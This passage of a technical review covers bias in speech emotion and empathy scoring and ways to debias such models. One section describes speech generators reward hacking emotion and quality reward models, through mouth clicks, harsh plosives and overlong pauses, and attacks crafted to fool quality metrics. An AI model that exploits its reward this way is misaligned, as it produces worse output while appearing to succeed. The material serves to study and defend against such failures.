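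Content scores should be the same for every accent, because the speakers all used the same script. Any difference would have to come from the model misrecognizing the words or from the accent directly influencing the score. Comparing each model's transcript with the script would help to tell which.

Delivery is harder to judge because an English test can reasonably mark down pronunciation that makes a speaker difficult to understand, but not an accent that is merely unfamiliar. Human raters also confuse the two. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) found that people rated Japanese-accented English lower than American English in every condition. Even when asked how human the speech sounded, native English speakers marked down strong accents more than Japanese raters did.

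As with gender stereotypes, a model that learns from such ratings can predict the listeners' scores well and still be unfair to the speakers. Testing it against more ratings from the same listeners won't reveal the unfairness.

When the speech is synthetic, another possible explanation is that the software imitates some accents less well than others. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) asked crowdworkers to rate the quality of synthetic voices from two commercial services. Among voices whose accents they identified correctly, quality ratings didn't differ significantly between American, African, Australian, British and Indian accents. The estimates were imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.2 points, and leaving out misidentified accents may have removed the worst imitations. Low-pitched voices scored significantly lower than high-pitched ones, by 0.31 points. Researchers who compare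 high and low synthetic voices could therefore mistake a difference in sound quality for an effect of pitch.

### Running the experiment on empathy scores

To carry these findings over to empathy, researchers could record many women and men saying the same supportive sentences, some warmly and some flatly. They would make several versions of each recording, changing one property at a time:

| Version | What it would show |
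| --- | --- |
| Processed, with no audible change | Effect of the software |
| F0 lowered by 10%, formants unchanged | Effect of lower pitch |
| F0 raised by 10%, formants unchanged | Whether the effect reverses |
| Formants shifted, F0 unchanged | Effect of apparent body size |
| Same speaker using a second accent | Effect of accent |

The model would score each version separately for empathy, as it would in use, and people would rate the same recordings. For pitch, the part of the effect that listeners don't share is

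excess effect = (model's score for raised − model's score for lowered) − (listeners' rating for raised − listeners' rating for lowered)

For example, if the model gives voices raised in pitch 4.9 out of 7 and lowered ones 4.4, while listeners give them 4.3 and 4.5, the excess is 0.5 − (−0.2), or 0.7 points. The model would score higher voices above lower ones even though listeners rated the lower ones higher.

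If the difference between two versions of a recording varies by about one point from recording to recording, about 200 recordings would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 points. The recordings should come from dozens of speakers.

The warm and flat performances would show whether the model can detect empathy at all. A model that gives every recording a 4 will pass any test for pitch or accent bias but is useless as a measure of empathy. Because listeners' own accents affect their ratings, researchers should repeat the comparison with listeners from different backgrounds. If a Nigerian counsellor sounds warm to Nigerian callers and distant to American ones, the model has no single human rating to match.

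## Speech generators that exploit an emotion recogniser

A flaw in an emotion score matters more once developers use the score to train a speech generator. The generator speaks a sentence, the recogniser (now the reward model) scores how well the voice expresses the requested emotion, and training adjusts the generator to score higher. The generator can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking.

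Ordinary tests can miss such flaws because they use recordings of people. Suppose a recogniser's anger score jumps whenever a clip contains a sharp click. People rarely click when they talk, so this barely affects the recogniser's accuracy on human speech, but a generator can raise its anger scores by putting a click in every sentence.

### Clicks that earned a reward

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, describe a case much like this. They started with CosyVoice2, a text-to-speech system in which a language model turns text into a sequence of codes for short pieces of sound. They trained it with an existing method called DiffRO, which calculates how each small change to the generator would change the reward:

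effect of a setting on the reward = (effect of the codes on the reward) × (effect of the setting on the codes)

Many other methods generate several versions of a sentence and shift the generator towards the ones that score best. DiffRO is more efficient because it calculates exactly how to change the generator to raise the reward model's score, but it does so even when the higher score comes from a flaw in that model.

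The generator learned to produce unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t"). According to Wang and colleagues, these raised the reward but made the speech sound worse. Harsh plosives may exaggerate a real sign of emotion, since angry people can pronounce consonants forcefully, but it's difficult to see what emotion a mouth click would express. The paper doesn't report how often these sounds occurred, or whether adding a click to a clean recording raises its score.

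### Three changes to the reward model

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward model on 10,000 clips of one man speaking Mandarin, which people had labelled with five emotions. They made three changes to the usual training.

The first, label smoothing, makes the model less confident. Instead of training it to give the labelled emotion a probability of 1, they used

target = (1 − ε) × label + ε / number of emotions

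With ε = 0.1 and five emotions, the target is 0.92 for the labelled emotion and 0.02 for each of the others. The generator's reward is the negative of the reward model's loss, so smoothing also removes an incentive to exaggerate. Raising the labelled emotion's probability from 0.92 to 0.99 would increase the reward without smoothing, but reduces it with smoothing.

The second change mixes clips together. The software takes a piece of one clip, up to half the length of another, adjusts its loudness and lays it over the other clip. The model then trains on both labels:

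loss = (1 − λ) × loss for the main clip's label + λ × loss for the added piece's label

The weight λ depends on how long and how loud the added piece is. This should train the model so that a brief sound has only a small effect on the result, which seems useful against clicks.

The third is adversarial training. For each clip, the software finds the small change to the model's internal embedding that would increase the loss most, then trains the model to give the right answer despite that change. Because the changes are made to the embedding rather than the sound, they needn't correspond to any speech a generator could produce.

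### What listeners heard

Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 sentences from each system on a scale of 1 to 5, separately for emotional expression and naturalness. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals.

| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CosyVoice2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on the emotional clips | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| Trained with DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
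| Trained with the revised reward model | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

Listeners gave the DiffRO system a higher emotion rating than the fine-tuned one, so it had learned more than how to exploit the emotion recogniser. Its naturalness rating was 0.11 points lower, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. But if the ratings are independent, that gap is about 1.5 standard errors and could be chance. The wide interval for DiffRO's naturalness rating is perhaps stronger evidence of a problem, because artefacts in only some sentences would widen it.

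The revised reward model did better than the original by 0.20 points for naturalness (about 2.5 standard errors) and 0.13 for emotion (about 1.9). It's less clear that the three changes caused the improvement, because the paper doesn't report whether the original reward model was also fine-tuned on the 10,000 clips. If it wasn't, some of the improvement may have come from the extra data.

Wang and colleagues also tested the reward models as emotion recognisers on three other speech collections. With the revised model, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 68.0% on the English collection IEMOCAP, and from 50.9% to 54.8% and from 64.4% to 81.7% on two Mandarin collections. They take this as evidence that the revised model is harder to exploit. The results show that it recognises emotion better in unfamiliar human speech, but those recordings may not contain the strange sounds that a generator might learn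 to produce.

### Whether the fix would survive another attempt

Training a generator against the revised model was an attempt to exploit it, and listeners liked the result, but one attempt is weak evidence that the model resists exploitation. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, trained small networks to alter recordings so that software would overrate their sound quality. They counted a success when the score rose by more than 0.3 points and at least one independent measure of the speech got worse. Against the same scoring model, one network succeeded on none of the recordings and another on 38%, although the two differed only in their random starting point.

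Alavi and Williamson also tried to fix a scoring model by training it on successful attacks. After two rounds, new attacks of the same kind succeeded 1.7% of the time, down from 22.6%. Training on random alterations, which required no attacker, did about as well (1.9%). But when the attacker used different compression software to alter the speech, attacks succeeded more often against the retrained models (13% to 16%) than against the original (6.5%). These models score quality rather than emotion, and the rates vary a lot between runs. Still, the results are a reason to test a revised emotion reward model against several new generators, including some that produce speech in a different way.

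### Adding a reward for clear words

Developers can also reward the generator for intelligible speech. In *HPRO* (Nie, Xing and colleagues, 2026), an emotional speech generator had a word error rate of 13.6% when the researchers removed every reward for content, compared with 3.8% to 5.0% for other versions.

Nie and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between emotion and content. But the version without content rewards also matched the intended emotion less well than the version without emotion rewards, with similarities of 0.584 and 0.637 according to a separate emotion model. Training for emotion alone therefore produced speech that was harder to understand and apparently no more emotional, as one would expect if the generator were exploiting its reward.

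A reward for clear words doesn't stop a generator from overdoing a legitimate cue. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, trained a Cantonese generator to sound like healthcare professionals talking to older adults. One score measured how closely the speech resembled the professionals' style, and another measured whether software could transcribe it. The reward combined them as

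reward = 2 × style × clarity / (style + clarity)

This falls to zero if either score does, so the generator couldn't give up one entirely to maximise the other. It still found a way to sound worse:

| | Silence per recording | Total length | Listeners' rating (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professionals | 5.4 s | 19.3 s | 3.45 |
| Generator before reward training | 5.4 s | 19.6 s | 3.55 |
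| Generator after reward training | 11.5 s | 27.6 s | 2.70 |

The professionals did speak slowly, so slow speech was a good indicator of their style within the range of the recordings. The generator went far outside that range, and the eight listeners, aged 66 to 83, disliked the result.

Han and colleagues fixed this by repeatedly adding the generator's own speech to the reward model's training data, ranked below the professionals' recordings, so that the reward model could learn from new exploits as they appeared. After five rounds, silence had fallen to 6.0 seconds and the rating had returned to 3.54, almost the same as before the reward training. A second stage with many more sentences raised the rating to 3.78.

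### A scorer that gave everything the same score

Reward training can also go wrong without any misleading sound. Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026), in *GSRM*, built a reward model that rates how natural a voice sounds in conversation. In one experiment they trained the reward model itself by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for giving scores close to people's ratings. They tried two rewards, where y is the human rating and ŷ the model's score:

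distance reward = −|y − ŷ|

kernel reward = exp(−(y − ŷ)² / 2σ²)

After reinforcement learning with the distance reward, the model gave nearly the same score to every recording. Its correlation with human ratings on speech from an unfamiliar system fell from 0.249 to 0.012. With the kernel reward, the correlation was 0.270.

An invented example shows how the formula can cause this. Suppose the model assigns a recording a 40% chance of a human rating of 2, a 30% chance of a 3 and a 30% chance of a 4. A score of 2 has an expected distance of 0.9 from the human rating and a score of 3 has 0.7, so 3 is the safer answer. For a better recording with the percentages for 2 and 4 swapped, the safest answer is again 3. With the kernel reward and σ = 0.5, the best answer is 2 for the first recording and 4 for the second, because the reward is much higher for an exact match than for a near miss, but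 only slightly higher for a near miss than for a large error.

Shen and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking, but it comes from the formula combined with the model's uncertainty and involves no acoustic cue. Because the collapsed reward model gives every attempt the same score, it would not steer a speech generator towards any particular output, as a reward model that favours clicks would.

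Plain supervised training on all the ratings worked better than either reward, with a correlation of 0.465. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports another failure of reward design, in which an emotion recogniser learned to list many emotion words because extra guesses improved its chance of a match and the metric ignored synonyms.

### Scoring the words and the voice separately

A single empathy score lets kind words make up for an unsuitable voice. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EchoChat*, tried to prevent this in a spoken-dialogue model. Their reward model gives each reply a content score from 0 to 5 and an audio score of 0 or 1 for whether the voice suits the user's emotional state. The reward for the reply is

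reward = w₁ × (content score / 5) + w₂ × (audio score)

where the two weights add up to 1.

The reward model was trained on about 200,000 examples built from 50,000 user recordings. A language model wrote replies ranging from harmful to fully supportive. Replies were also synthesised in a deliberately wrong tone, such as an excited voice answering an unhappy user. These mismatched examples matter most here, because a model that ignored the voice would get them wrong.

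The all-or-nothing audio score may also help, since making a voice more dramatic doesn't raise the score if the voice already suits the user. *Echo-N1* (2025), a study of reward models for empathetic dialogue, found less reward hacking with binary rewards than with continuous ones.

A speech generator could still exploit this design in two ways. First, the scores are added, so with equal weights a perfectly worded reply in the wrong tone still gets half the maximum score. Second, speech software generated both the suitable and unsuitable voices from style instructions. If its "comforting" style always had some incidental quality, such as a particular pitch or breathiness, the reward model could learn to reward that quality.

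The evaluation doesn't show that the design prevents exploitation. Adding the response reward raised the average score for replies from 8.49 to 9.26 out of 10, but the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did little better than chance at choosing replies by tone from a single recording. Wang, Liu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between the automatic and human scores for replies. Those scores cover words and voice together, so the correlation is only weak evidence of how well Gemini judged the voice.

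Gemini scored EchoChat's voice 4.65 out of 5, below Qwen3-Omni (4.80) and Covo-Audio (4.75). EchoChat's overall lead came from its words. Three people who rated 20 samples per system slightly preferred EchoChat's voice, scoring it 4.7 against 4.6 for Qwen3-Omni.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the safeguards. Doing so would require training one version of EchoChat without the mismatched voices and another on a single combined score, and having people rate the voices as the reward rose. If the combined score kept climbing after people's ratings had started to fall, and the separate scores didn't, that would show that the design helps.

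### Whether generators exploit pitch

No study described here reports that a generator exploited pitch. Wang, Gao and colleagues don't report pitch measurements for their generator. Han and colleagues found that after reward training, their generator's pitch varied 18% more than in the professionals' recordings, up from 2% more beforehand. But the pauses changed much more, and nobody tested whether the extra pitch variation earned any reward.

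Pitch can also change because the reward doesn't measure it. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025), a generator trained to produce speech that software could transcribe accurately became more monotonous, and listeners found its speech unnatural.

The reward model in *GSRM* comes closest to openly relying on pitch. Its training included written descriptions of each vowel's pitch, loudness and length. Leaving out the pitch descriptions lowered its correlation with human ratings by more than 0.12, the largest drop for any of the three. But when Shen and colleagues used the model to train a speech generator, listeners preferred the new intonation in 66% of comparisons and the old in 16%. The generator may have learned to use pitch better, which is the purpose of a naturalness reward.

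An empathy reward could work less well. In the Columbia YouTube collection, empathetic segments were lower in pitch, softer and slower than neutral ones. A generator rewarded by a model trained on those clips might keep lowering its pitch after this stopped making it sound more caring to listeners, much as Han's generator kept adding pauses. To check, a developer could track the generator's average F0 during training, then raise the finished clips to the generator's pre-training pitch and score them again. If the reward falls but listeners find the clips just as empathetic, the generator has been exploiting pitch.

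## Training models to ignore gender, speaker and other confounds

A developer who finds that a score depends on a speaker's gender or identity can try to train the dependence out of the model. Wang, Gao and colleagues revised the reward model in *RRPO* to make it resist strange sounds in general, but the methods used against gender and speaker identity target one confound at a time, and most need that confound labelled in the training data. Pitch carries emotion as well as gender, so a method that removes information about gender can also remove information about emotion.

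### Reweighting the training clips

The simplest method leaves the recordings alone and changes how much each one counts during training. A clip's weight is

w = P(label) × P(confound) / P(label, confound)

Each clip's weight is the share of clips that would have its combination of label and confound if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. In an invented set of 1,000 clips, women spoke 400 of the 500 high-rated clips and men spoke 400 of the 500 low-rated ones. Half the clips are rated high and women spoke half of all the clips, so the expected share of every combination is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. High-rated clips by women make up 40% of the set, so each gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625, as does each low-rated clip by a man. The other two combinations make up 10% each, so their clips get a weight of 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5.

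The rule "above 160 Hz means empathetic" classifies 800 clips correctly and 200 incorrectly. After reweighting, each group counts as 500 clips, so the rule's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%.

Reweighting doesn't stop a model from using pitch, but it changes which pitch rules score best. If the model can use only one cut-off, "below 200 Hz means empathetic" is now among the best rules, with a weighted accuracy of 75%. The direction is right, since the high-rated clips are lower in pitch within each gender. But the rule labels every man's clip empathetic, so it classifies all the women's clips correctly but can't tell the men's apart. The model needs to take gender into account to get every clip right.

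Each rare clip also gets a large weight, which makes training less stable. A standard formula for the effective number of clips, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 640 for the 1,000 weighted clips. If the imbalance were 20 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, the effective number would be about 180.

*EMO-Debias* tested 13 methods after removing training clips until one gender had about 20 times as many as the other for each emotion. Men were the majority for some emotions and women for others. The study trained a small classifier on WavLM embeddings and tested it on unaltered data. The gap in the table is the typical difference in recall between women and men across emotions.

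| Training | MSP-Podcast: F1 | MSP-Podcast: gap | CREMA-D: F1 | CREMA-D: gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbalanced data, no correction | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Unbalanced data, reweighted | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Surplus clips discarded | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Balanced data, no correction | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

*EMO-Debias* rates reweighting as the most effective of the methods that use gender labels, with F1 comparable to the uncorrected model's. That assessment is reasonable for CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech, but reweighting lowered F1 by six points on the podcast clips. The last row also shows that a gap of 0.08 to 0.10 remains with balanced data, so the imbalance wasn't the only cause.

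Reweighting may have closed less of the gap on CREMA-D because the rare groups had so few clips. One of the training sets had 58 sad clips by women and two by men. The formula would give each of the men's clips a weight of 24 and each of the women's 0.21. (*EMO-Debias* describes weighting by how common each gender is, so its actual weights may have differed.) A model can fit the two heavily weighted clips by memorising them, which teaches it little about how other men sound when they are sad, and reweighting cannot help at all if the training set has no clips of sad men.

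### Measuring pitch against the speaker's own average

Speaker normalisation changes the feature instead:

normalised F0 = F0 − the speaker's mean F0

If a woman has a high-rated clip at 195 Hz and a low-rated one at 205 Hz, subtracting her mean pitch of 200 Hz turns them into −5 and +5. A man's high-rated clip at 115 Hz and low-rated clip at 125 Hz also become −5 and +5 when his mean of 120 Hz is subtracted. The rule "below zero means empathetic" then works for both speakers, and the model doesn't need their gender to apply it.

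Subtracting each speaker's mean pitch works only if each speaker has clips with both ratings. If every clip by one woman is high-rated at 195 Hz and every clip by another is low-rated at 205 Hz, all of them become 0 and the signal disappears. An uneven mix of ratings distorts the signal. A counsellor with four high-rated clips at 195 Hz and one low-rated clip at 205 Hz averages 197 Hz, so her high-rated clips become −2 Hz. A colleague with the opposite mix averages 203 Hz, so her one high-rated clip becomes −8 Hz. The counsellor who is usually warm now looks less warm in her high-rated clips than her colleague does, although the original pitch was the same.

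Subtracting an average pitch (F0) in hertz makes a 20% rise look larger for a high voice than for a low one. Researchers often convert pitch to semitones instead, using 12 × log₂(F0 / mean F0), which makes a 20% rise 3.2 semitones for everyone. *Normalization through Fine-tuning* (2025) lists semitones and z-scores among the usual methods.

There is little evidence on how much normalising pitch for each speaker helps emotion recognition. Pepino and colleagues improved recall by normalising with each actor's own clips, but they normalised a whole embedding, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of normalising pitch.

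People seem able to judge whether a pitch is high or low for a speaker without knowing that speaker's average. *Normalization through Fine-tuning* describes an experiment in which listeners heard a single vowel from a stranger and could tell where it fell in the stranger's pitch range. They must have used something else in the voice, perhaps the formants. A model could in principle do the same, but only if it keeps some information about who is speaking. If training removes everything that distinguishes men from women, the model could lose the ability to tell whether 180 Hz is high or low for a given speaker.

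### Training against a second classifier

Adversarial training does try to remove that information. A second classifier, called the adversary, tries to predict the confound from the model's embedding, and the model learns to recognise emotion while making the adversary fail:

loss = emotion loss − λ × adversary's loss

A larger λ puts more pressure on the model to hide the confound. Developers often implement this with gradient reversal. A gradient describes how a small change to each of a network's settings would change a loss, and training uses it to decide which way to adjust them:

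1. The network turns a clip into an embedding and passes it to both the emotion classifier and the adversary.
2. The adversary adjusts its own settings to predict the confound better.
3. The software multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before passing it back to the network, which therefore changes in the direction that makes the confound harder to predict.
4. The emotion gradient passes back unchanged, so the network also gets better at emotion.

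*Towards Adversarial Learning of Speaker-Invariant Representation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2019) trained an emotion recogniser against a speaker classifier. *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) still uses gradient reversal to discourage the model from using speaker identity as a shortcut.

Removing all information about a confound would do harm if the confound and the label are associated in the training data. In the 1,000 clips, 80% of the women's clips and 20% of the men's have high ratings. A model whose score carries no information about gender must label the same share of each group empathetic. If that share is half, the model can be right about at most 70% of the women's clips, because it misses 30 of every 80 high-rated ones, and at most 70% of the men's. Any other share from 20% to 80% gives the same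 overall limit. Even a model that could detect empathy perfectly would therefore get at least 30% of these clips wrong under this constraint.

Balancing the data first avoids this conflict. Another way to avoid it is to give the adversary the correct emotion label, so that the model is penalised only for gender information beyond what the label implies. *Gender de-biasing in speech emotion recognition* (Gorrostieta, Lotfian and colleagues, 2019) did this with a model that scored arousal in podcast clips. Only 18% of its training clips were by women.

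They also tried a simpler penalty with no adversary:

loss = prediction loss + α × (gender gap in recall for low arousal + gender gap in recall for high arousal)

Both gaps are absolute values, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the concordance correlation coefficient between the model's scores and listeners' ratings on the test set.

| Method | All speakers | Women minus men |
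| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.684 | −0.234 |
| Adversary | 0.518 | +0.072 |
| Recall penalty | 0.661 | −0.171 |

The adversary reversed the gender gap in agreement, but overall agreement fell so far that the model probably got much worse for men. The recall penalty lowered overall agreement only slightly, but it also did little to narrow the gender gap in agreement. It did shrink the gap in recall from −0.067 to −0.016, but that figure is the signed sum of the gaps for low and high arousal. If a model rated every woman's arousal too high, its recall for women would be better on high arousal and worse on low arousal, and the two gaps would cancel. A model that used pitch as a shortcut would be expected to make this error, so the measure could miss it.

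Gorrostieta and colleagues trained each version ten times with different random starting points. The results of adversarial training varied widely on the validation data, so a single good run is weak evidence for the method.

### Fooling the adversary without hiding the confound

Gradient reversal trains the model to raise the adversary's loss, which isn't the same as removing the information. An adversary that gives each of two genders a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If the model's features lead it to give the correct gender a probability of only 10%, its loss is 2.30. Gradient reversal favors the second outcome, even though reversing the adversary's answer would recover the gender. The adversary usually corrects this error as it trains, and the model then changes again, which may be one reason the training is unstable.

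Choi, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SISER*, avoid this by rewarding uncertainty instead of error. The model tries to maximise the entropy of the adversary's answer:

H = −Σ pₖ × ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that the adversary gives to speaker k. With eight training speakers, H is highest, at 2.08, when the adversary gives each a probability of one in eight. H is near zero when the adversary is confident, even if it picks the wrong speaker, so training does not reward misleading it into a confident wrong answer.

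Choi and colleagues trained a wav2vec 2.0 network on IEMOCAP, with eight actors for training, one for validation and one for testing, and repeated this ten times. Average recall on the test actors was 56.5% with no adversary, 57.0% with gradient reversal and 60.6% with the entropy version.

The improvement is uncertain. *SISER* also lists the entropy version's result for each of the ten repetitions, apparently on the validation actors, and gives their mean as 62.7%. The listed results average 59.6%, compared with 59.2% for the model with no adversary, and the entropy version beat that model in only four repetitions. The test figures could still be right, but they need to be checked.

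Choi and colleagues used ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker-recognition network, as the adversary because they argue that a stronger adversary removes more speaker information. The reasoning is sound, since adversarial training pushes a model to remove only what the adversary can detect. But they didn't train a new speaker classifier on the finished embeddings, so they didn't measure how much speaker information remained. A strong adversary may also remove emotional information, which *Maestro-EVC* (2025), a paper on converting the emotion in a voice, warns that ECAPA-TDNN embeddings may contain.

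*EMO-Debias* reports a much worse result for adversarial training against gender. On CREMA-D, the difference in how often the model predicted each emotion for women and men shrank from 0.10 to 0.04, but the gap in recall between them grew from 0.28 to 0.64. The paper suggests that removing gender information disrupted the relationships between emotions that occur together.

A mistake in the calculation seems more likely. The gender gap in F1 was 0.66, close to the overall F1 of 0.64, as it would be if one gender's F1 had been counted as zero. But a model that failed on every clip by one gender couldn't have kept an overall F1 of 0.64 when the uncorrected model had 0.65. The gap and the overall F1 are also close for a second speech network. These gaps are therefore poor evidence against adversarial training, though F1 on the podcast clips did fall from 0.43 to 0.39 with it.

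### Adding altered recordings

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training clips that change the confound but keep the label. Training a model on the same angry sentence in a woman's voice and a man's, with the same label, should make it less likely to associate anger with either gender.

*CO-VADA* does this without gender labels, using voice conversion software that makes one person's recording sound like another person. It first trains an emotion classifier but stops early, when the classifier has probably learned only the easiest patterns. For each emotion, it splits the clips into those that are easy for this classifier and those that are hard. It then randomly pairs easy clips with hard ones, converts each easy clip to the voice in its paired hard clip, and keeps the easy clip's emotion label. Finally, it trains a new classifier on the original and converted clips.

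On CREMA-D with the same 20 to 1 imbalance, the gap in recall fell from 0.278 to 0.233 and F1 was nearly the same (0.651 and 0.653). Converting randomly chosen pairs reduced the gap to 0.240, so most of the benefit came from training on the emotions in more voices, not from the sorting into easy and hard. The gap barely changed for happiness (0.379 to 0.374) or anger (0.277 to 0.270).

A gap of 0.233 is also larger than the 0.17 that *EMO-Debias* reports for reweighting in a nearly identical set-up. One reason may be that *CO-VADA* can't ensure that a woman's clip gets a man's voice. Methods that don't use gender labels generally left larger gaps in *EMO-Debias* too. On the podcast clips with WavLM, the best of them had a gap of 0.18, compared with 0.08 for reweighting. Developers should therefore use reliable gender labels when they can get them, although many collections don't have them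 and speakers may not want to supply them.

The weak point is the assumption that the emotion label stays correct after conversion. *CO-VADA* reports no test in which people listened to the converted clips and confirmed the emotion. *Why disentanglement-based speaker anonymization systems fail at preserving emotions?* (2025) studied software that disguises a speaker's identity and found signs that the processing had removed acoustic information about emotion. If conversion makes an angry clip sound neutral, keeping the label "angry" trains the model to classify neutral-sounding speech as angry.

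Shifting the pitch is simpler than converting the voice but riskier, because it can hide a useful cue along with the difference between women and men. In the invented clips, the women's high-rated speech is at 195 Hz and their low-rated speech at 205 Hz. If a developer shifts the pitch of each copy at random by up to 10% in either direction, the high-rated copies range from 175.5 to 214.5 Hz and the low-rated ones from 184.5 to 225.5 Hz. If high-rated and low-rated copies were equally common, the best pitch cut-off would classify only about 63% of the women's copies correctly, down from 100% before the shift.

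Pitch conveys emotion through its rise and fall as well as its average. When *EmoSteer-TTS* (2025) removed the emotion from generated speech, the rise and fall became noticeably flatter for angry, disgusted, happy and surprised voices. The changes were less predictable for fear and sadness. Shifting pitch by a fixed percentage preserves this movement, whereas augmentation that flattened or randomised it would probably destroy more of the emotion.

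A developer could check whether changing a clip's pitch also changes how empathetic it sounds by having people rate a sample of the altered clips. An altered clip can keep its original label if listeners hear the same empathy at both pitches, but otherwise it needs a new one.

### Erasing a direction from the embedding

Linear erasure works on embeddings that a network has already produced, so it needs no retraining of the network. For a confound with two groups, it finds the direction in which the groups' average embeddings differ and removes it. The best-known version is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which changes each embedding x to

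x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average embedding. W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction associated with the confound, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Afterwards the groups have the same average embedding, and a linear classifier such as logistic regression, trained on the same embeddings to predict the group, can do no better than one that ignores the embeddings.

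If the embedding is a single number, such as F0, erasing gender gives every clip the same value. In the 1,000 clips, that value would be the overall average of 160 Hz, and the 10 Hz difference due to empathy would be lost. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, so some of that difference could remain in other directions.

Information about gender could remain after erasure. Suppose that one of the numbers representing each recording is then −3 or +3 for women and −1 or +1 for men, with both signs equally common. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression can't use this number to tell them apart, but a rule based on distance from zero separates them perfectly.

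Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, found that traces of gender can survive erasure in versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT that transcribe speech. They erased gender from the embeddings before each layer, after which linear classifiers detected it little better than chance. But a small nonlinear network could still detect gender, especially in the early layers, and those layers made it almost completely available to a linear classifier again. The erasure lasted only towards the end of the network.

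Transcription accuracy fell more with HuBERT than with wav2vec 2.0. With wav2vec 2.0, the word error rate rose from 23.96% to 24.18% on one collection and from 2.76% to 2.77% on another. With HuBERT, it rose from 19.23% to 21.57% and from 2.07% to 2.90%. The last increase means 40% more errors, although Krishnan and colleagues call the effect minimal.

Erasure can also fail on new speakers. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) used LEACE to remove speaker identity from HuBERT embeddings. They fitted it on 40 speakers, then trained and tested a linear classifier on 40 others, and the classifier could still tell the new speakers apart to a substantial degree. When they fitted LEACE on the same recordings that they used to train the classifier, the speaker information was gone, as the mathematics guarantees.

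Fitting LEACE on 1,172 speakers helped only a little when it still removed just 40 directions. Removing more directions hid more of the speaker's identity, and the embeddings still distinguished speech sounds well until about 500 had been removed. Gender may be easier to erase than identity because new speakers mostly belong to groups the method has already seen.

Neither experiment tested emotion, where erasure could do more harm. A vowel's identity doesn't depend on who says it, but the pitch that helps to identify a speaker also changes with mood. According to *LEACE* (2023), the method can erase a continuous quantity, which could include average F0, though the guarantee then covers only linear predictions judged by squared error. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a way to remove nonlinear traces too, tested on text embeddings. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the concept harder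 to recover but leaves less room for other information.

Lin and colleagues found that the gender gap in emotion recognition followed the mix of emotions in the training clips more closely than any bias they measured in the embeddings. Rebalancing that mix may therefore be a better first step than changing the embeddings.

### Which part of pitch to remove

Every method needs someone to decide what counts as the confound. For pitch, it helps to split the F0 of a clip into parts:

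F0 = average for the speaker's gender + the speaker's usual difference from that average + the change in this clip

The oncology recordings suggest that changes in a speaker's own pitch can matter for empathy, since clinicians mostly lowered their pitch when giving bad news. Speaker normalisation keeps these changes and removes pitch differences between genders and between individual speakers. Erasing F0 entirely removes all three.

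The training data can't show which parts belong in the score. At least three histories could have produced the 1,000 clips:

- The researchers happened to collect warm recordings of women and cold recordings of men. The association with gender is an accident, and a model should ignore it.
- The women in this organisation really did speak more warmly, for example because the men mostly handled billing. A correct score would still be higher for women on average, but because of how they spoke, not because of their gender.
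- Women and men spoke equally warmly, and listeners gave women higher ratings. Only a model of perceived empathy should reproduce those ratings.

The table of pitches, genders and ratings is the same in all three cases, so no algorithm given only the table can distinguish them. The developer needs to know how the clips were collected and what the score is for. New ratings of pitch-shifted recordings would also help.

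In some datasets, the confound can't be separated from the label. *SelfTTS* (2026), which describes a speech generator, considers a collection in which only one speaker is expressive. Recognising that speaker and recognising emotional speech are the same task there, so an ordinary adversary trained on speaker labels can't remove speaker information and keep the emotion. An empathy collection with only one warm counsellor would have the same problem. The remedy is to record that counsellor speaking coldly and other people speaking warmly.

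### Checking a repair

A good repair can lower a model's score on the original test. On the 1,000 clips before weighting, the rule that reweighting favours, "below 200 Hz", is right 60% of the time, and the shortcut, "above 160 Hz", is right 80% of the time. A developer who compared them on that test would choose the shortcut. When women and men are balanced at each rating, "below 200 Hz" is right 75% of the time and "above 160 Hz" 50%.

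Even the balanced score does not show that the rule "below 200 Hz" labels every man empathetic. Developers should therefore report results separately for each combination of gender and true label. They should also compare the repaired model with an unrepaired one on each group, to see whether a gap closed because results improved for the worse-off group or declined for the better-off group.

A developer can check whether information about the confound remains by training a new classifier, called a probe, on the repaired embeddings. Testing with the adversary used in training is not enough, because the model was trained to make that classifier fail and a new one may still succeed. Naowarat and colleagues' design is a good template. It uses one set of recordings to fit the eraser, another to train the probe and a third to test it. For a confound such as speaker identity, the people whose recordings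 are used to fit the eraser should not appear in the other two sets. At least one probe should be nonlinear, and for pitch it should predict F0 in hertz as well as gender.

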